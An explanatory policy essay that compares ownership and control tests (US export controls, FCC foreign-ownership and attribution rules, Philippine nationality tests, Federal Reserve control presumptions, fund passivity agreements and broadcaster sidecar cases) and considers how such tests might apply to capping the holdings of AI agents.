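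The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more organisations on the list. It borrowed the Treasury's approach, according to Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS’s New 50 Percent Rule*. The rule also applied to owners on a list of military users and to some people under Treasury sanctions, and it counted direct, indirect and combined stakes, according to Reed Smith's *BIS adopts 50% rule to cover affiliates of listed entities*. If three organisations on these lists owned 20, 20 and 10 percent of a foreign buyer, the restrictions would apply to it. If its owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

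This gave exporters a lot more to check. They can look up a customer's name on a list in seconds, but to apply a 50 percent rule they also have to find out who owns the customer, and who owns those owners, often from foreign records.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported that the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The restrictions will return in January unless the Bureau acts again. It plans to consider the public comments on the original rule in later rulemaking.

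Six weeks is too short to learn whether the rule stopped goods from reaching listed companies. The suspension resulted from trade negotiations, so it isn't evidence against the 50 percent test.

### Foreign stakes in American broadcasters

US law sets a 25 percent benchmark for foreign ownership of a company that controls a broadcaster, though the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can approve more. The FCC applies this benchmark to the "controlling U.S. parent". Amendments that took effect in May 2026 define that parent as the first controlling US company above the licence holder that does not itself hold such a licence, according to *Revisions to FCC Foreign Ownership Rules Take Effect May 11 2026*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

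The FCC counts equity and votes separately. To calculate indirect equity, it always multiplies the percentages along the chain. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), a foreigner who owns 30 percent of company A, which owns 40 percent of parent company B, has 12 percent of B's equity, even if A in fact controls B.

Voting percentages multiply along the chain too, except that a link of 50 percent or more counts as 100 percent, as does a smaller link that carries actual control. If the foreigner holds 30 percent of A and A holds 70 percent of B, the foreigner is treated as holding 30 percent of B's votes but only 21 percent of its equity. The holding exceeds the benchmark only because of the votes.

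Separate rules for partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) depend on whether an investor is "insulated", meaning that the agreement keeps them out of running the business. An insulated investor counts as holding a share of the votes equal to their share of the equity, even if they have no votes. An investor who is not insulated counts as holding all the votes that the partnership or LLC has in the company below, and the same is true of a manager who owns no part of the LLC.

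The FCC's rules can attribute votes to someone who does not control them. The radio group Connoisseur Media asked the FCC to approve a role for Oliver Price, a British citizen, in the LLC that ultimately controls it. The FCC's *Connoisseur Media Holdco, Inc. Seeks Foreign Ownership Ruling* (2026) lists him with 0 percent of the equity and 100 percent of the votes, although an American, Jeffrey Warshaw, controls all the votes. Price is "deemed" to hold them because he is not insulated.

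The same petition shows how a loan can become a foreign stake. An investment vehicle called Falcon owned 29 percent of a company that held 91.25 percent of the equity of Connoisseur's US parent. Multiplying the two percentages gives Falcon 26.5 percent of the parent, but only some of Falcon's investors were foreign. Falcon's owner also held notes that it could convert into shares, which would raise the 29 percent to 47.5 percent and the 26.5 percent to as much as 43.3 percent. Together with some warrants, the conversion could have raised total foreign equity in the parent from 20.37 percent to 34.38 percent. Connoisseur did not count the notes as equity before conversion, though it did count warrants that investors had already paid for. In August 2026, the FCC cleared Connoisseur for up to 100 percent foreign ownership (Coats 2026, *FCC Gives Connoisseur the Green Light On Foreign Stake*).

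Long chains also make it easy to count one stake several times. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists seven foreign entities that needed approval for stakes in Paramount, which owns the CBS television network. Four are links in one Abu Dhabi chain, each listed with the same 12.8 percent, two are links in a Qatari chain with the same 10.6 percent, and one is Saudi, with 15.1 percent. The seven figures add up to 87.5 percent, but the three countries' funds had only 38.5 percent between them. The shares carried no votes, though the FCC's rules deemed each fund to have votes equal to its equity. *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the FCC approved the request in September.

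For AI agents, the rule about managers is the most useful of these. An agent that ran an LLC would normally have no equity in it, so proportional counting would put its holding at zero. If the FCC's rule for managers applied to software, the agent would count as holding all of the LLC's votes in the next company down the chain.

### Narra Nickel and the grandfather rule

The Philippine constitution reserves most mining for citizens and for companies that are at least 60 percent Filipino-owned. In 2007 the mining company Redmont challenged three rivals that had applied for mining rights on the island of Palawan. Redmont argued that a Canadian company, MBMI, really owned all three.

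In *Narra Nickel Mining v. Redmont Consolidated Mines Corp*, Velasco (2014), writing for the Philippine Supreme Court, described two tests for counting Filipino ownership. Under the control test, if a shareholding company is at least 60 percent Filipino-owned, all the shares it holds count as Filipino. The grandfather rule traces the shares back to that company's own shareholders and counts only the Filipino proportion.

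McArthur Mining, one of the three, had 10,000 shares. MBMI held 3,998 of them, and another company, Madridejos, held 5,997. Three Filipinos and two foreigners held one share each. Madridejos was two-thirds Filipino on paper, so under the control test all the McArthur shares it held counted as Filipino. Adding the three Filipinos' shares brought the total to 6,000, or exactly 60 percent.

But MBMI also owned a third of Madridejos, so under the grandfather rule only two-thirds of the 5,997 shares, about 3,998, counted as Filipino. The three individual shares brought the Filipino total to 40.01 percent, and McArthur failed the test. The second company, Tesoro, had the same structure and result. Filipino ownership of the third, Narra, was 39.64 percent.

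The companies argued that the grandfather rule applied only when Filipino ownership appeared to be below 60 percent. Velasco replied that anyone trying to get around the law would make sure to show 60 percent on paper. That is plainly right, but it doesn't settle when officials should look further. Velasco (2015), in *Narra Nickel Mining and Development Corp. v. Redmont Consolidated Mines Corp*, answered that officials apply the control test first and treat a company that fails it as foreign. If it passes, they use the grandfather rule only where there are signs that foreigners have the real ownership or control.

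The sign in this case was that Olympic Mines, a Filipino company, had agreed to buy two-thirds of Madridejos's shares but had paid nothing for them. MBMI had supplied 99.79 percent of the paid-in capital.

Justice Marvic Leonen (2014) dissented in *Narra Nickel Mining and Development Corp. v. Redmont Consolidated Mines*, arguing that the grandfather rule had no basis in statute and that unpredictable rules deter investors. In his 2015 dissent, he accepted the rule as a supplement to the control test but still objected that the panel that first heard the case had no power to decide a company's nationality.

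His point about predictability has some merit, since an investor can't easily tell in advance what will make an official suspicious. But the Filipino majority was doubtful because MBMI, supposedly a minority investor, had paid for nearly everything, and the multiplication did not reveal that. The grandfather rule would still have given 40.01 percent if Olympic had paid for its shares and made its own decisions, even though Olympic would then have controlled Madridejos and, through it, most of McArthur's votes.

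Velasco also dealt with the worry that tracing could go on forever. A 1977 memorandum from the Philippine securities regulator suggested stopping after two levels of companies if the shares trade on an exchange, and after three if they do not. Such a limit keeps the work manageable, but anyone who knows the limit can get around it by adding another company to the chain.

### The same chain under each rule

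The table applies these rules to the chain from the start of this section and to a version where the investor owns 40 percent of A instead of 60 percent. In both cases, the investor is a foreigner under US sanctions and the only foreign owner, all the companies are corporations, and a 40 percent stake does not give its holder actual control.

| Method | Investor has 60% of A, and A has 50% of B | Investor has 40% of A, and A has 50% of B |
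|---|---|---|
| Medicare disclosure | 30% | 20% |
| OFAC's 50 percent rule | 50%, so sanctions cover B | 0%, so they do not |
| FCC, equity | 30% | 20% |
| FCC, votes | 100% | 40% |
| Philippine control test | 30% | 0% |
| Philippine grandfather rule | 30% | 20% |

In the 60 percent version, the investor's holding in B ranges from 30 to 100 percent, depending on the test. The FCC's vote count gives 100 percent because both links are at least 50 percent. Under the Philippine control test, A is only 40 percent Filipino, which is too little for all its shares to count as Filipino, so the test multiplies the percentages along the chain and gives 30 percent.

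In the other version, A is exactly 60 percent Filipino, and the foreign stake counts as zero under both the control test and OFAC's rule. An investor could therefore bring its counted stake to zero under either rule by selling a fifth of A, while the proportional count would fall only from 30 to 20 percent.

A cap on AI agents might need both methods, because proportional counting suits a limit on wealth and all-or-nothing counting suits a limit on the companies an agent can direct. If a cap used only all-or-nothing counting, an agent could hold 49 percent of any number of companies without any of those companies' own holdings counting toward its cap.

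### Cross-holdings and the ownership matrix

Multiplying ownership stakes along a chain works if the chain has an end. But companies sometimes own shares in each other, which can make the chain circular.

Economists handle this with a matrix, a table of numbers, called A. Each row is an owner, each column is a company it might own, and each entry is a direct stake. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives A², which contains all the stakes held through one intermediate company. A³ contains those held through two, and so on. Adding them all up gives the total stakes:

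A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix version of dividing.

Suppose X owns 60 percent of Y, Y owns 50 percent of Z, and Z owns 20 percent of X. Going once round the circle multiplies a stake by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.06. Every stake therefore counts once, then another 0.06 times, then another 0.0036 times, and so on, for a total of 1/0.94, or about 1.064. X's indirect stake in Z, for example, rises from 30 percent to 31.9 percent. The full results are:

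| Owner | Total stake in X | Total stake in Y | Total stake in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.4% | 63.8% | 31.9% |
| Y | 10.6% | 6.4% | 53.2% |
| Z | 21.3% | 12.8% | 6.4% |

Some of these numbers make little sense as shares of a company. X has 63.8 percent of Y and outside investors directly own another 40 percent, which adds up to 103.8 percent. Each company also owns 6.4 percent of itself.

The formula counts companies as owners even though other people own them. Starting with the outside investors solves this problem. If F is a matrix of their direct stakes, F(I − A)⁻¹ gives what they ultimately own. In this example, outsiders directly hold 80 percent of X, 40 percent of Y and 50 percent of Z. X's outside investors ultimately own 25.5 percent of Z, Y's own 21.3 percent and Z's own 53.2 percent, which adds up to 100 percent.

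Larger cross-holdings distort the first formula's results much more. If two companies each own 90 percent of the other, the formula gives each a 474 percent stake in the other. Someone who owned the remaining 10 percent of both would ultimately own all of both, and the second formula correctly gives this result.

But the directors of each company could vote its 90 percent of the other, keep one another in office and ignore that owner. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, prevents this by barring a company from voting shares it holds in its majority owner. That rule would not stop Z from voting its 20 percent of X in the three-company example, because Y owns exactly half of Z, which is not a majority.

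If two companies own 100 percent of each other, I − A has no inverse and neither formula gives an answer, because the companies have no outside owner. An AI agent running both companies would have no human shareholders above it, and a cap that applied only to ultimate owners would not cover it.

### Why percentages misstate power

Even a correctly traced percentage may be a poor measure of power. Suppose three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the votes, and decisions need a majority. The 40 percent holder has no more power than the others, because any two of the three can form a majority and none can do so alone.

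The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures voting power. If shareholders join in support of a proposal one at a time, one of them is the "pivot" whose votes turn a losing side into a winning one. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which they are the pivot. With stakes of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the second shareholder to join is always the pivot. Each shareholder is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one-third. The result is the same with stakes of 49, 49 and 2 percent, so the shareholder with 2 percent has as much power as each of the others. If one of the large holders bought 2 percentage points from the other, it would have 51 percent and an index of 1.

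The index for A's 50 percent stake in B, in the first chain, also depends on who owns the rest of B. If one other shareholder owns it all, each can block the other and each has an index of one-half. If two others own 25 percent each, A's index is two-thirds, because A can win a vote with either of them and they can't win without A. Neither OFAC nor the FCC would count A's stake differently in the two cases.

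The index assumes that every order is equally likely, which is often wrong. If the two 30 percent holders always vote together, they have 60 percent and the 40 percent holder has no power. The same would be true if those two holders were copies of one AI agent that always voted alike.

A shareholder's power also depends on who votes. Paul, from Knobel's example, has 30 percent of a company and no power if Mary has the other 70 percent. If seventy investors have 1 percent each instead, Paul's power index is about 42 percent. If only half of those investors vote, it rises to about 83 percent without Paul buying any shares.

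## Control without a majority: the banking test

The Shapley–Shubik index requires a list of every shareholder and a guess about who will vote with whom. US banking regulators use a cruder method. They look at an investor's share of the votes together with its other ties to the company, such as board seats, contracts and non-voting shares.

The method comes from the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which determines which companies the Federal Reserve supervises because they control a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the notice that introduced the current rule, sets out the Act's definition. One company controls another if it does any of the following:

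- It owns, controls or has the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the other company's directors.
- It has a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies, as found by the Federal Reserve after notice and a chance for a hearing.

The 25 percent test doesn't depend on how much the other shareholders own. If Paul and Mary from Knobel's example were companies, Paul's 30 percent would count as control of the company they own, even though Mary wins every vote with 70 percent. Mary would control it too, so a cap that used this test would count that company against both of their limits.

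Congress added the controlling-influence test in 1970 because an investor could stay below 25 percent, elect fewer than half the directors and still direct a bank's policies. The Federal Reserve and the courts have read the test broadly. An investor can have a controlling influence without being able to decide any important question alone. In 1997, a federal appeals court wrote that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough.

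A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve examines it, sets capital and liquidity requirements for it, and expects it to support the bank financially. The Federal Reserve also restricts the company's other business and its transactions with the bank. A retailer or a private equity firm could hardly operate under those restrictions, so it has to avoid control if it wants bank shares. The same definition of control applies when a bank invests in another company, so some banks objected that a strict test would keep them from investing in technology start-ups.

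### The 2020 tiers

The Act presumes that an investor with less than 5 percent of the voting shares does not control the company. Between 5 and 25 percent, the Federal Reserve has to look at the facts. It did this case by case for decades, then published much of its practice as presumptions in 2020. The table, based on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), shows which ties lead it to presume control at each level of voting stake.

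| Tie to the company | Under 5% of votes | 5–9.99% | 10–14.99% | 15–24.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | No presumption, but electing a majority is control under the Act | A quarter of the board, or enough seats to make or block major decisions | As at 5%, or more than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company | As at 10%, or the chair |
| Shared executives | No limit | Two, or the chief executive alone | Two, or the chief executive alone | One |
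| Business dealings | No limit | 10% of the company's revenue or expenses | 5%, or any dealings not on market terms | 2%, or any dealings not on market terms |
| Contractual rights | A contract to manage the company | A management contract, or any right that significantly restricts major decisions | Same as at 5% | Same as at 5% |
| Total equity, with or without votes | One-third | One-third | One-third | One-third |

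A shared executive is an employee or director of the investor who also has a senior management job at the company. A board member generally counts as the investor's if the investor nominated them or employed them in the past two years. On a board of twelve, a 9 percent investor can have two such directors but not three, because three would be a quarter of the board.

The contractual rights are mostly vetoes, such as the power to stop the company from merging, paying dividends, entering a new line of business or replacing a senior executive. A right to be consulted, or to receive the information ordinary shareholders get, generally doesn't count.

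The tiers rest on the idea that votes and other ties reinforce each other. A large customer can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and if it also has 15 percent of the votes, it can oppose directors who ignore the threat. The other ties therefore have to shrink as the voting stake rises. The limit on business dealings follows this pattern most closely, falling from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.

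Some of the limits don't tighten as an investor's share of the votes grows. An investor with 24 percent of the votes can have the same fraction of the board as one with 5 percent, provided none of its directors is the chair. The equity limit is the same in every tier. It covers non-voting shares because a company has reason to please any shareholder whose sale of a large block would alarm the market.

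The Federal Reserve presumes that one company controls another if it directs the other's general management or core business under a contract, even if it owns no shares. The same goes for a general partner, a trustee or the managing member of an LLC. Like the FCC's rule for LLC managers, this presumption would suit an AI agent with no equity, except that the Act covers only control by companies.

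The Federal Reserve may also treat a company as controlling a bank after the company sells part of its controlling stake. It presumes continued control if the company controlled the bank through its votes or its power to elect directors within the past two years and still has at least 15 percent of the votes, unless an unrelated owner has a majority. The Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions has no such two-year period.

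### How the Federal Reserve counts votes

The investor's voting stake determines which column of the table applies, and the Federal Reserve counts options toward that stake more broadly than the SEC, which generally counts only those that can be exercised within 60 days. The Federal Reserve usually counts an option from the day the investor gets it, even if it can't be exercised for years, and assumes it will yield the most shares its terms allow.

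Some commenters wanted the same 60-day limit, or wanted to exclude options that would lose money if exercised. The Federal Reserve replied that if those options were excluded, a change in the share price could suddenly put an investor in control of a bank before the investor could apply for approval.

A company with 5 percent or more of a bank's votes must add to its total any shares in the bank owned by its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. No proof that these people acted together is needed, unlike under the group rule in securities law. If a company owns 5 percent of a bank and its directors own 20 percent, the company is treated as having 25 percent and controls the bank outright. If it owned 4.9 percent, its directors' shares would not count. The rule does not apply to a company with less than 15 percent if its directors and other insiders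 own a majority of the bank's shares, since those individuals are probably the ones in control.

This counting doesn't help if regulators don't know who owns the shares. For example, the foreign bank BCCI secretly bought First American, a Washington banking group, through nominees.

### A 9 percent investor and a 4.9 percent investor

Suppose a payments company owns 9 percent of a bank's voting shares. The bank has $200 million in annual revenue, and $24 million of that, or 12 percent, comes from the payments company. This is above the 10 percent limit, so the Federal Reserve presumes that the company controls the bank.

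The payments company could reduce the dealings to less than $20 million, or sell shares until it had less than 5 percent of the votes, a level at which dealings have no limit. If it bought more shares, the limit would fall to $10 million at 10 percent of the votes and $4 million at 15 percent.

The test measures dealings only against the bank's revenue and expenses. The Federal Reserve had proposed measuring them against the investor's as well, but commenters pointed out that a contract that matters a great deal to the investor may matter little to the bank. The Federal Reserve accepted that such a contract gives the investor a reason to interfere but not necessarily the power.

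An investor can also cross the limit because the bank's revenue falls. If the payments company had cut its dealings to $19 million and the bank's revenue then fell to $180 million, the dealings would be 10.6 percent of revenue. Some commenters asked for a grace period, but the Federal Reserve thought using annual figures already gave companies enough time to adjust.

Suppose an investment company has 4.9 percent of the votes in a different bank. The bank has 100 million common shares of equal value, 60 million voting and 40 million non-voting. The investor owns 2.94 million voting shares and 30 million non-voting shares, or 32.94 percent of the equity. This is just under the one-third limit, so the Federal Reserve does not presume control. Another 400,000 non-voting shares would put the investor over the limit.

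This works only if the investor can't turn its non-voting shares into voting ones. If it could, the rule would already count them as voting shares, so the investor would have 32.94 million of 90 million votes, or 36.6 percent, and would control the bank under the 25 percent test. It can avoid this by buying shares that gain votes only after it sells them in certain ways, such as in a wide public offering.

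An investor may not be able to get around the equity limit by lending to the bank instead of buying shares. The Federal Reserve can count a loan as equity if it works like equity, for example because it has a very long term and ranks behind the bank's other debts. The Federal Reserve expects to do this only in unusual cases, to prevent evasion.

The bigger weakness is that the 4.9 percent investor could also provide most of the bank's revenue and have a veto over its mergers and dividends without triggering any of the presumptions. A company with 5 percent of the votes, no other shares and the same veto would trigger one. The Federal Reserve set a minimum stake because many ordinary loan agreements contain vetoes, and it did not want to treat every lender as controlling its borrowers. That is a good reason to exempt lenders with no shares, but a much weaker one for exempting an investor with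 almost a third of the equity.

### Rebutting the presumptions

An investing company can dispute a presumption of control after the Federal Reserve issues a preliminary finding that it has a controlling influence. The company has 30 days to offer a plan to end the relationship, apply for permission to keep it, or contest the finding. This procedure was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

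A company that contests the finding submits written evidence, including a description of its ties to the bank and why they do not amount to control. The payments company, for example, might try to show that the bank could easily replace its business, or that a much larger shareholder always outvotes it. If important facts are in dispute and the company asks for a hearing, the Federal Reserve must hold one or use another suitable proceeding. It then makes a final decision.

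A presumption of non-control applies to a company that holds less than 10 percent of every class of voting shares and has none of the ties that trigger a presumption of control. Before 2020, the limit was 5 percent. The Federal Reserve can overcome the presumption of non-control with evidence that the company has a controlling influence.

Neither presumption applies to a company with between 10 and 25 percent of the votes and no triggering ties. The Federal Reserve generally doesn't expect to find control in such cases, but it can. One example it gives is a business relationship that is hard to replace and necessary for a bank's core functions, even if little money is involved. A company whose software keeps a bank's accounts might have such a relationship, and a bank could come to depend on an AI agent in the same way.

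Control hearings have been rare, according to *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Updating Controlling Influence Framework*, a client note from the law firm White & Case (Wall, Cuccinello and colleagues, 2020). The Federal Reserve also encourages companies to contact its staff about difficult cases, so much of the judgment on the facts probably still happens in private.

### Promises to stay passive

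An investor can also make a passivity commitment, a promise not to use its shares to influence a bank. The Federal Reserve used to require standard commitments from many minority investors before treating them as non-controlling. It stopped routinely requiring them in 2020, but still uses commitments for mutual fund groups, employee share-ownership plans and special situations.

Commitments matter most for the big managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company in an index. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that at the end of 2021, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held a median of 21.9 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, giving them 24.9 percent of the votes cast. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) cited these estimates in a board paper that called for closer monitoring of fund managers.

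The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises some banks. It applies the Change in Bank Control Act, which generally requires investors to give notice before they acquire control of a bank. The FDIC presumes that an investor with at least 10 percent of the votes has control if nobody else has a larger stake or if the bank's shares are registered under the securities laws. A fund manager can reach that level simply because its customers keep putting money into its funds.

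Vanguard signed a passivity agreement with the FDIC in 2019. From then on, Vanguard and other managers could certify their own compliance, the trade publication Banking Dive reported. According to the FDIC's board paper, the agency relied mainly on those certificates to check whether managers kept their promises.

Vanguard accepted stricter terms in the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement*, signed on 27 December 2024. Its funds can together hold just under 15 percent of an FDIC-supervised bank or the bank's parent without filing a notice, and each fund can hold just under 10 percent. In return, Vanguard may not seek board seats, propose directors, file shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their votes. It also may not try to influence a bank's lending, prices, dividends or staffing. It can still vote, and it can talk to managers to evaluate proposals.

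Some of these promises are stricter than the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule. The Federal Reserve used to be concerned about control when an investor threatened to sell its shares unless a bank changed course, or asked other shareholders to support it on an issue. Since 2020 neither action has created a presumption of control, but Vanguard's agreement prohibits both.

Vanguard still does much of the checking itself. Every year it carries out an internal audit, certifies that it has complied with the agreement, lists any departures from it and names each covered bank in which it has at least 9 percent of a class of voting shares. From December 2027, an outside auditor must also check its controls every three years. Vanguard must keep detailed minutes of its meetings with banks' directors and senior managers for seven years and provide them if the FDIC asks. The FDIC can take enforcement action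 over a violation, though either side can end the agreement with 120 days' notice.

Minutes and audits are better evidence than a signed certificate, but Vanguard writes the minutes itself. Jonathan McKernan, then a member of the FDIC's board, said in a statement carried by Markets Media's *Vanguard Agrees New Passivity Agreement With FDIC* that the agency would need to watch informal contacts with bank managers closely. That monitoring would still miss a manager who knows how Vanguard usually votes and acts accordingly. An AI agent's messages could all be recorded, which would make a similar promise easier to check if the agent had no other way to communicate.

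The agreement does not cover the large banks that the Federal Reserve regulates, according to Banking Dive. The FDIC asked BlackRock to sign nearly identical terms, but BlackRock argued that its existing passivity agreement with the Federal Reserve was enough (Fortune, *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares*, 2025). The FDIC extended its deadline twice. The two sides were still trying to reach a settlement in mid-February 2025 (Johnson and Brush, *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes*, 2025).

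In July 2024 the FDIC also proposed a rule that would require advance notice of some stakes large enough to trigger its presumption of control, including stakes in a bank's parent, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *FDIC Voices Concern over Bank Holdings of Large, Passive Fund Managers* (2025). The agency's priorities changed under the Trump administration. In March 2025 its board rescinded its 2024 policy on bank mergers and withdrew four other Biden-era proposals (Long, Naib and Behar, *Bank Mergers*, 2025).

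### Whether publishing the tiers helps investors avoid them

One objection to the Federal Reserve's tiers is that investors can use them to work out exactly how to avoid supervision. Wall and colleagues' note, published the month after the Federal Reserve adopted the rule, includes a one-page chart of the conditions an investor has to meet to avoid the main presumptions of control. At least one commenter on the draft rule had warned that companies might gain more influence over banks without being supervised, and wanted the Federal Reserve to keep judging each case on its facts.

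But the rule is often meant to keep investors below a limit. An investor that gives up a board seat or a veto to avoid a presumption has less influence over the bank. The objection is much stronger at the 5 percent line, where selling a few shares removes the limits on business dealings, shared executives and vetoes all at once.

The old standard was also hard to defend. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that investors could sometimes learn the doctrines only from a few people trained in "the subtle hermeneutics of Federal Reserve lore". An unwritten standard mostly favors those who can afford lawyers who know how the staff think, and people can still plan around it. Some commenters expected clearer rules to help banks raise money faster.

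The presumptions largely ignore who owns the rest of the company, which makes them easier to follow but less accurate. A 20 percent stake generally counts the same whoever owns the other 80 percent. Commenters asked for an exemption where another shareholder has a majority, but the Federal Reserve refused, partly to keep the rule simple. It also rejected stricter treatment of investors in widely held companies, since an investor could then trigger a presumption just because other shareholders had sold their shares to the public.

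The Federal Reserve's main protection against avoidance is its power to find control even when no presumption applies. This is an advantage over a fixed percentage, but the Federal Reserve weakened it by announcing that it generally doesn't expect to use the power. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) noted that the rule appeared to raise various questions of interpretation, and Wall and colleagues thought its success would depend on how far the staff followed it. If the Federal Reserve almost never looks beyond the presumptions, an investor with 4.9 percent of the votes and a third of the equity can treat those presumptions as fixed limits.

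## Control through contracts, loans and licences: broadcasters, airlines and TikTok

The Federal Reserve mostly looks at an investor's contracts when the investor also has shares. But one company can run another without owning any of it. Suppose a small company with two employees holds the licence for a television station. A large broadcaster sells the station's advertising, makes its news programmes, guarantees the small company's bank loan and has an option to buy the station at a fixed price. The small company could refuse the broadcaster's requests, but it would lose most of its income and perhaps its loan. It also has little reason to make the station more valuable, because the broadcaster can take any gain by using the option.

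The US television industry calls a licence holder like this a "sidecar". An AI agent that ran a company would usually be in the broadcaster's position. It would have contracts and passwords, and the business would depend on it, but it would own no shares.

### The national audience cap

Until August 2026, the FCC barred any company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of US television households. A draft of the order that repealed this cap, the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), traces it to 1941, when the limit was three stations. The FCC later raised the limit to five, then seven, then twelve. In 1985 it added a limit of 25 percent of households, so that a company could not use its twelve stations to cover all the biggest cities. In 1996 Congress had the FCC raise this to 35 percent and drop the limit on the number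 of stations. The FCC chose 45 percent in 2003, and Congress lowered it to 39 percent the following year.

A station's "reach" includes every television household in its local market, even if hardly any of them tune in. A company with two stations in a market counts that market once.

Stations on UHF, the higher broadcasting frequencies, were counted as reaching only half the households in their markets. If a company had a station on VHF, the lower frequencies, in a market with 6 percent of the country's households, and UHF stations in markets with 4 and 2 percent, its official reach was 6 + 2 + 1, or 9 percent, although 12 percent of households could receive its stations. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households and stay within the cap.

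The UHF discount made sense in 1985, when UHF signals were weaker than VHF signals. That reason disappeared in 2009, when stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, for which UHF is at least as good. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in 2017, on the grounds that it could not change the discount without also reconsidering the cap. The outdated rule thus doubled the limit for some owners for 17 years. A cap on AI agents that discounted some assets would need an expiry date for the discount.

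### Which ties counted as owning a station

The cap applied to anyone with a "cognizable interest" in a station, and the FCC's attribution rules define which interests qualify. These rules remain in force after the repeal because the FCC also uses them to limit how many stations a company may own in one local market.

| Tie to a station | When it counts as ownership |
|---|---|
| Voting shares | From 5 percent, or 20 percent for some passive institutions |
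| Being an officer or director | Generally always |
| Share in a partnership or LLC | Unless the agreement keeps the investor out of running the business |
| Loans and shares of any kind | Above 33 percent of the licence holder's combined debt and equity, if the investor also supplies over 15 percent of the station's programmes or has another station in the market |
| Supplying programmes | Above 15 percent of weekly airtime, if the supplier has another station in the market |
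| Selling advertising | Above 15 percent of weekly advertising time, if the seller has another station in the market, but the FCC dropped this rule in 2017 |
| Option to buy | Not until the holder uses it, unless the rule on loans applies |

The treatment of options is much looser than in banking, where the Federal Reserve usually counts an option from the day an investor gets it.

Two of the contract rules apply only if the companies have stations in the same market. That is reasonable for a limit on local concentration, since a broadcaster that sells advertising for its only local rival has removed a competitor. It makes less sense for a national cap, because a broadcaster could supply all of a station's programmes in a city where it had no station of its own, and the programme rule would not count that city towards the broadcaster's national reach.

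The FCC also has a broader test. A licence holder may not hand over control without the FCC's permission, and the FCC judges who has control by who sets the station's programming, hires its staff and manages its money. It has seldom used this test against sidecars.

### Sinclair, Glencairn and Cunningham

In 1991 the broadcaster Sinclair wanted to buy a second station in Pittsburgh, but FCC rules then allowed a company only one per market. Sinclair sold its existing station to Edwin Edwards, who had managed it, and went on supplying most of the programmes under a contract. Edwards built up a company called Glencairn that had similar arrangements with Sinclair in other cities. He controlled the votes in Glencairn, but most of the equity belonged to the mother of the brothers who control Sinclair and to trusts for her grandchildren.

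The FCC started counting such contracts as ownership in 1999. In 2001 it found that Sinclair had taken control of Glencairn without permission. It fined each company $40,000 but let them go on working together. Glencairn then changed its name to Cunningham, the mother's maiden name.

Cunningham came up again when Sinclair agreed in 2017 to buy Tribune Media for $3.9 billion and had to sell some stations to stay within the national cap. Sinclair proposed to sell two stations, in Dallas and Houston, to Cunningham and a third, WGN in Chicago, to Steven Fader for $60 million. Fader was a car dealer with no experience in broadcasting and a business partner of Sinclair's chairman. Sinclair would then have sold WGN's advertising, supplied much of its programming and held an option to buy the station back within eight years.

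Each of these buyers would have held legal title to a licence, but in July 2018 the FCC questioned whether Sinclair would remain the real owner and whether it had been honest about the sales. The FCC sent the merger to a hearing before a judge, which usually takes so long that the deal fails. Sinclair offered to drop the sales to Fader and Cunningham, but Tribune abandoned the merger in August.

Sinclair agreed in May 2020 to pay $48 million, the largest civil penalty a broadcaster had ever paid to the FCC. The settlement also covered two unrelated investigations, so it is unknown how much of the penalty was for the disguised sales. Losing the merger was probably a bigger deterrent than the penalty. A regulator that can refuse permission has more power over a company than one that can only fine it afterwards.

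### Nexstar, Mission and a New York station

Nexstar, the largest owner of US television stations, bought Tribune instead in 2019. To stay within the cap, it sold the New York station WPIX to another broadcaster, Scripps, but kept an option to buy it back. T Dog Media's *Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting fined by FCC over New York’s WPIX* (2024) reports that Nexstar transferred the option to Mission Broadcasting, which used it to buy WPIX for $75 million, far less than a New York station is normally worth. Nexstar promised not to interfere in the station's operations, and the FCC approved the sale.

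Mission had worked with Nexstar for more than twenty years. Nexstar ran much of the business of Mission's stations, guaranteed Mission's bank debt and held options to buy the stations. At WPIX, Nexstar supplied programmes and sold the advertising.

In March 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar had taken control of WPIX. Next TV's *FCC Orders Mission To Sell WPIX New York, Fines Nexstar $1.2 Million* quotes the FCC's finding that the companies' conduct "before, during, and after" the purchase had given Nexstar "de facto control". New York has about 6 percent of US television households, and WPIX gets no UHF discount, so adding the station put Nexstar well over the cap.

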